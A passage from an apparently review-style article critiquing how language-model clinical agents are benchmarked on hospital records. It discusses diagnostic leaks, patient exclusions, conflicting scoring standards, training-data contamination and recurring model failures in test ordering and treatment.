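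The exclusions matter more for Decision2Care, because it reads the history directly. Without them, many of its pulmonary embolism cases would have started with a history that revealed the diagnosis. The exclusions left only 15 patients with pulmonary embolism, so one diagnosis changes the accuracy for that group by almost 7 percentage points.

The unmasked radiology reports in MIRA's published software are a separate leak. Radiologists in real hospitals name the disease, so leaving the name in is realistic, but an agent then gets credit for a diagnosis it only had to copy.

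Excluding patients also changes the mix of diseases, which can hide the effect of closing a leak. Zhang and colleagues' agent, running on GLM-5, correctly diagnosed 89.7% of all 551 MIRA-v2 patients. In Bao and colleagues' study, after the leaks were closed, it scored slightly higher, at 90.8%, on the 437 who remained. But the excluded patients had diseases that GLM-5 diagnosed less accurately, as a group, than the abdominal ones. Weighting its accuracy for each disease in the second study by the original numbers of patients gives about 89%, which is no improvement. This estimate is rough because the accuracy for all 90 patients with a clot is based on only the 15 who remained, and because the two studies used different judges.

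The physician comparison has the same problem. MIRA's board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of their 290 patients in the seven shared diseases, while Decision2Care's accuracy on the 437 patients was 87.3%. Ferber and colleagues haven't published which admissions the physicians read, so Bao and colleagues couldn't compare the results patient by patient. They could only match the mix of diseases, which lowered Decision2Care's accuracy to 84.6% and its lead from almost 10 points to 7.

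### Three standards for the same order

A study can compare a model's orders with what the hospital did, with what a guideline recommends, or with what physicians do in the same simulation. These standards differ greatly for antibiotics in appendicitis.

The board-certified physicians in the MIRA simulation followed the guideline summary for 13% of their patients, while the hospital's first-day care followed it for 66%, as scored by Bao and colleagues' judge. MIRA scored 55%, so how good it looks depends on which of the two it is compared with. The two studies used different patients and judges, but the gap between the physicians and the hospital is far too wide for those differences to explain. The simulated setting is the more likely cause.

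The hospital's own figure depends on what is counted. Bao and colleagues also checked whether patients had received any antibiotic at all, and 84.7% of those with appendicitis had. The gap between 84.7% and 66% is probably mostly patients who received an antibiotic that the judge didn't accept. Some of those choices may have been correct at the time, since the records begin in 2008 and the guideline dates from 2020. Ferber and colleagues cite changing guidelines and local drug lists as reasons why hospital prescriptions are an unstable reference, and the same objection applies when a judge marks old prescriptions against new advice.

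Standards for tests can conflict as well. In an invented case, a patient has pain below the right ribs, and the hospital's only scan was a CT. Agent A requests an ultrasound, as the cholecystitis guideline prefers, is told that there is none, and then requests the CT. Agent B requests the CT immediately. If an extra order counts twice as much as a missed one, as in MIRA's procedure score, their distances from the recorded imaging are

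*Agent A: 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0 + 2) = 0.67*

*Agent B: 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0 + 0) = 0*

Agent B matches the record perfectly, but DxEvolve's guideline score, which counts only the first scan, would rank the other agent higher. Neither score is wrong, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about which agent orders tests better.

A checklist can contradict the guideline it is based on. Bao and colleagues' treatment checklist, which extends the one from MIMIC-CDM, requires antibiotics for every patient with diverticulitis. The American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons permits treatment without them in selected uncomplicated cases. Bao and colleagues knew this and kept the old rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. That is a fair reason, but an agent that withheld antibiotics where the guideline allows it would lose points.

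### One hospital, and records that models may have seen

Apart from the journal cases, all the environments in the table use records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Several share patients, and MIMIC-CDM and MIRA probably do too, since both include people with the same four abdominal diseases from the same database. A result that appears in three of these studies has therefore not been independently replicated three times. An unusual practice at the hospital's laboratory, or a mistake in a shared dataset, would affect all three.

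Hager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results carry over to other languages or countries.

Evaluations outside Boston have so far tested other skills more than test ordering. DxEvolve's notes improved diagnosis at a Chinese hospital. Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care on emergency patients from Stanford, but only to predict who would die, because the Stanford data has no presenting history or clinical notes. Its predictions for 555 patients with pulmonary embolism were about as good as in Boston. This is encouraging for the general method, but it doesn't show that the agent would choose the right scan at Stanford.

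The other worry is that a model may have read the records during training. Meta says it trained Llama 2 only on publicly available data, which makes this unlikely for that model, but Ferber and colleagues couldn't rule it out for GPT-4o.

A model that recognised a patient from earlier exposure to the records could name the disease after two or three requests, which would make its test ordering look more efficient than it was.

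An experiment by Bao and colleagues suggests that Decision2Care's diagnoses depend on the test results. They replaced the results that confirm each disease with normal findings, for example giving a patient with pancreatitis a normal lipase, and ran the work-ups again. Accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 22.2%. It should have dropped much less if the agent had memorised the patients or found the answer elsewhere in the file. The same experiment would be worth running on the language-model agents.

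### Failures that recur, and failures of the 2024 models

A failure that appears under several designs is less likely to be caused by any one of them. Skipped tests are the clearest example. OASST had no list of tests and Decision2Care had a menu, but in both cases some pancreatitis patients were diagnosed without a test for either pancreatic enzyme. Models have also skipped the physical examination, from WizardLM in 2024 to GPT-OSS-120B in 2026.

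Incomplete treatment also persists, though no longer in every model. On Bao and colleagues' checklist, GLM-5 ordered 81.5% of the indicated treatments and GPT-OSS-120B ordered 83.5%. Among the cholecystitis patients who had their gallbladder removed and whom GPT-OSS-120B diagnosed correctly, it recommended the operation for only two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 5 ordered 95.1% of the indicated treatments, so a strong model can largely avoid these omissions without a fixed menu.

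Models have also continued to confuse gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder, from Meditron to Decision2Care. This may be partly due to the records, because the difference can depend on a few words in an ultrasound report.

Other failures have so far appeared on this scale only in the Llama 2 models. These models often invented tools, and their accuracy on a disease could change sharply when they received the same findings in a different order. They also often did better with part of a patient's file than with all of it.

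It is harder to say whether newer models still misread laboratory values. Hager and colleagues' labelling test would be easy to repeat, but the later studies of these patients do not report results from such a test. Decision2Care receives abnormal values already labelled, and DxEvolve's published example still contains a misread white cell count.
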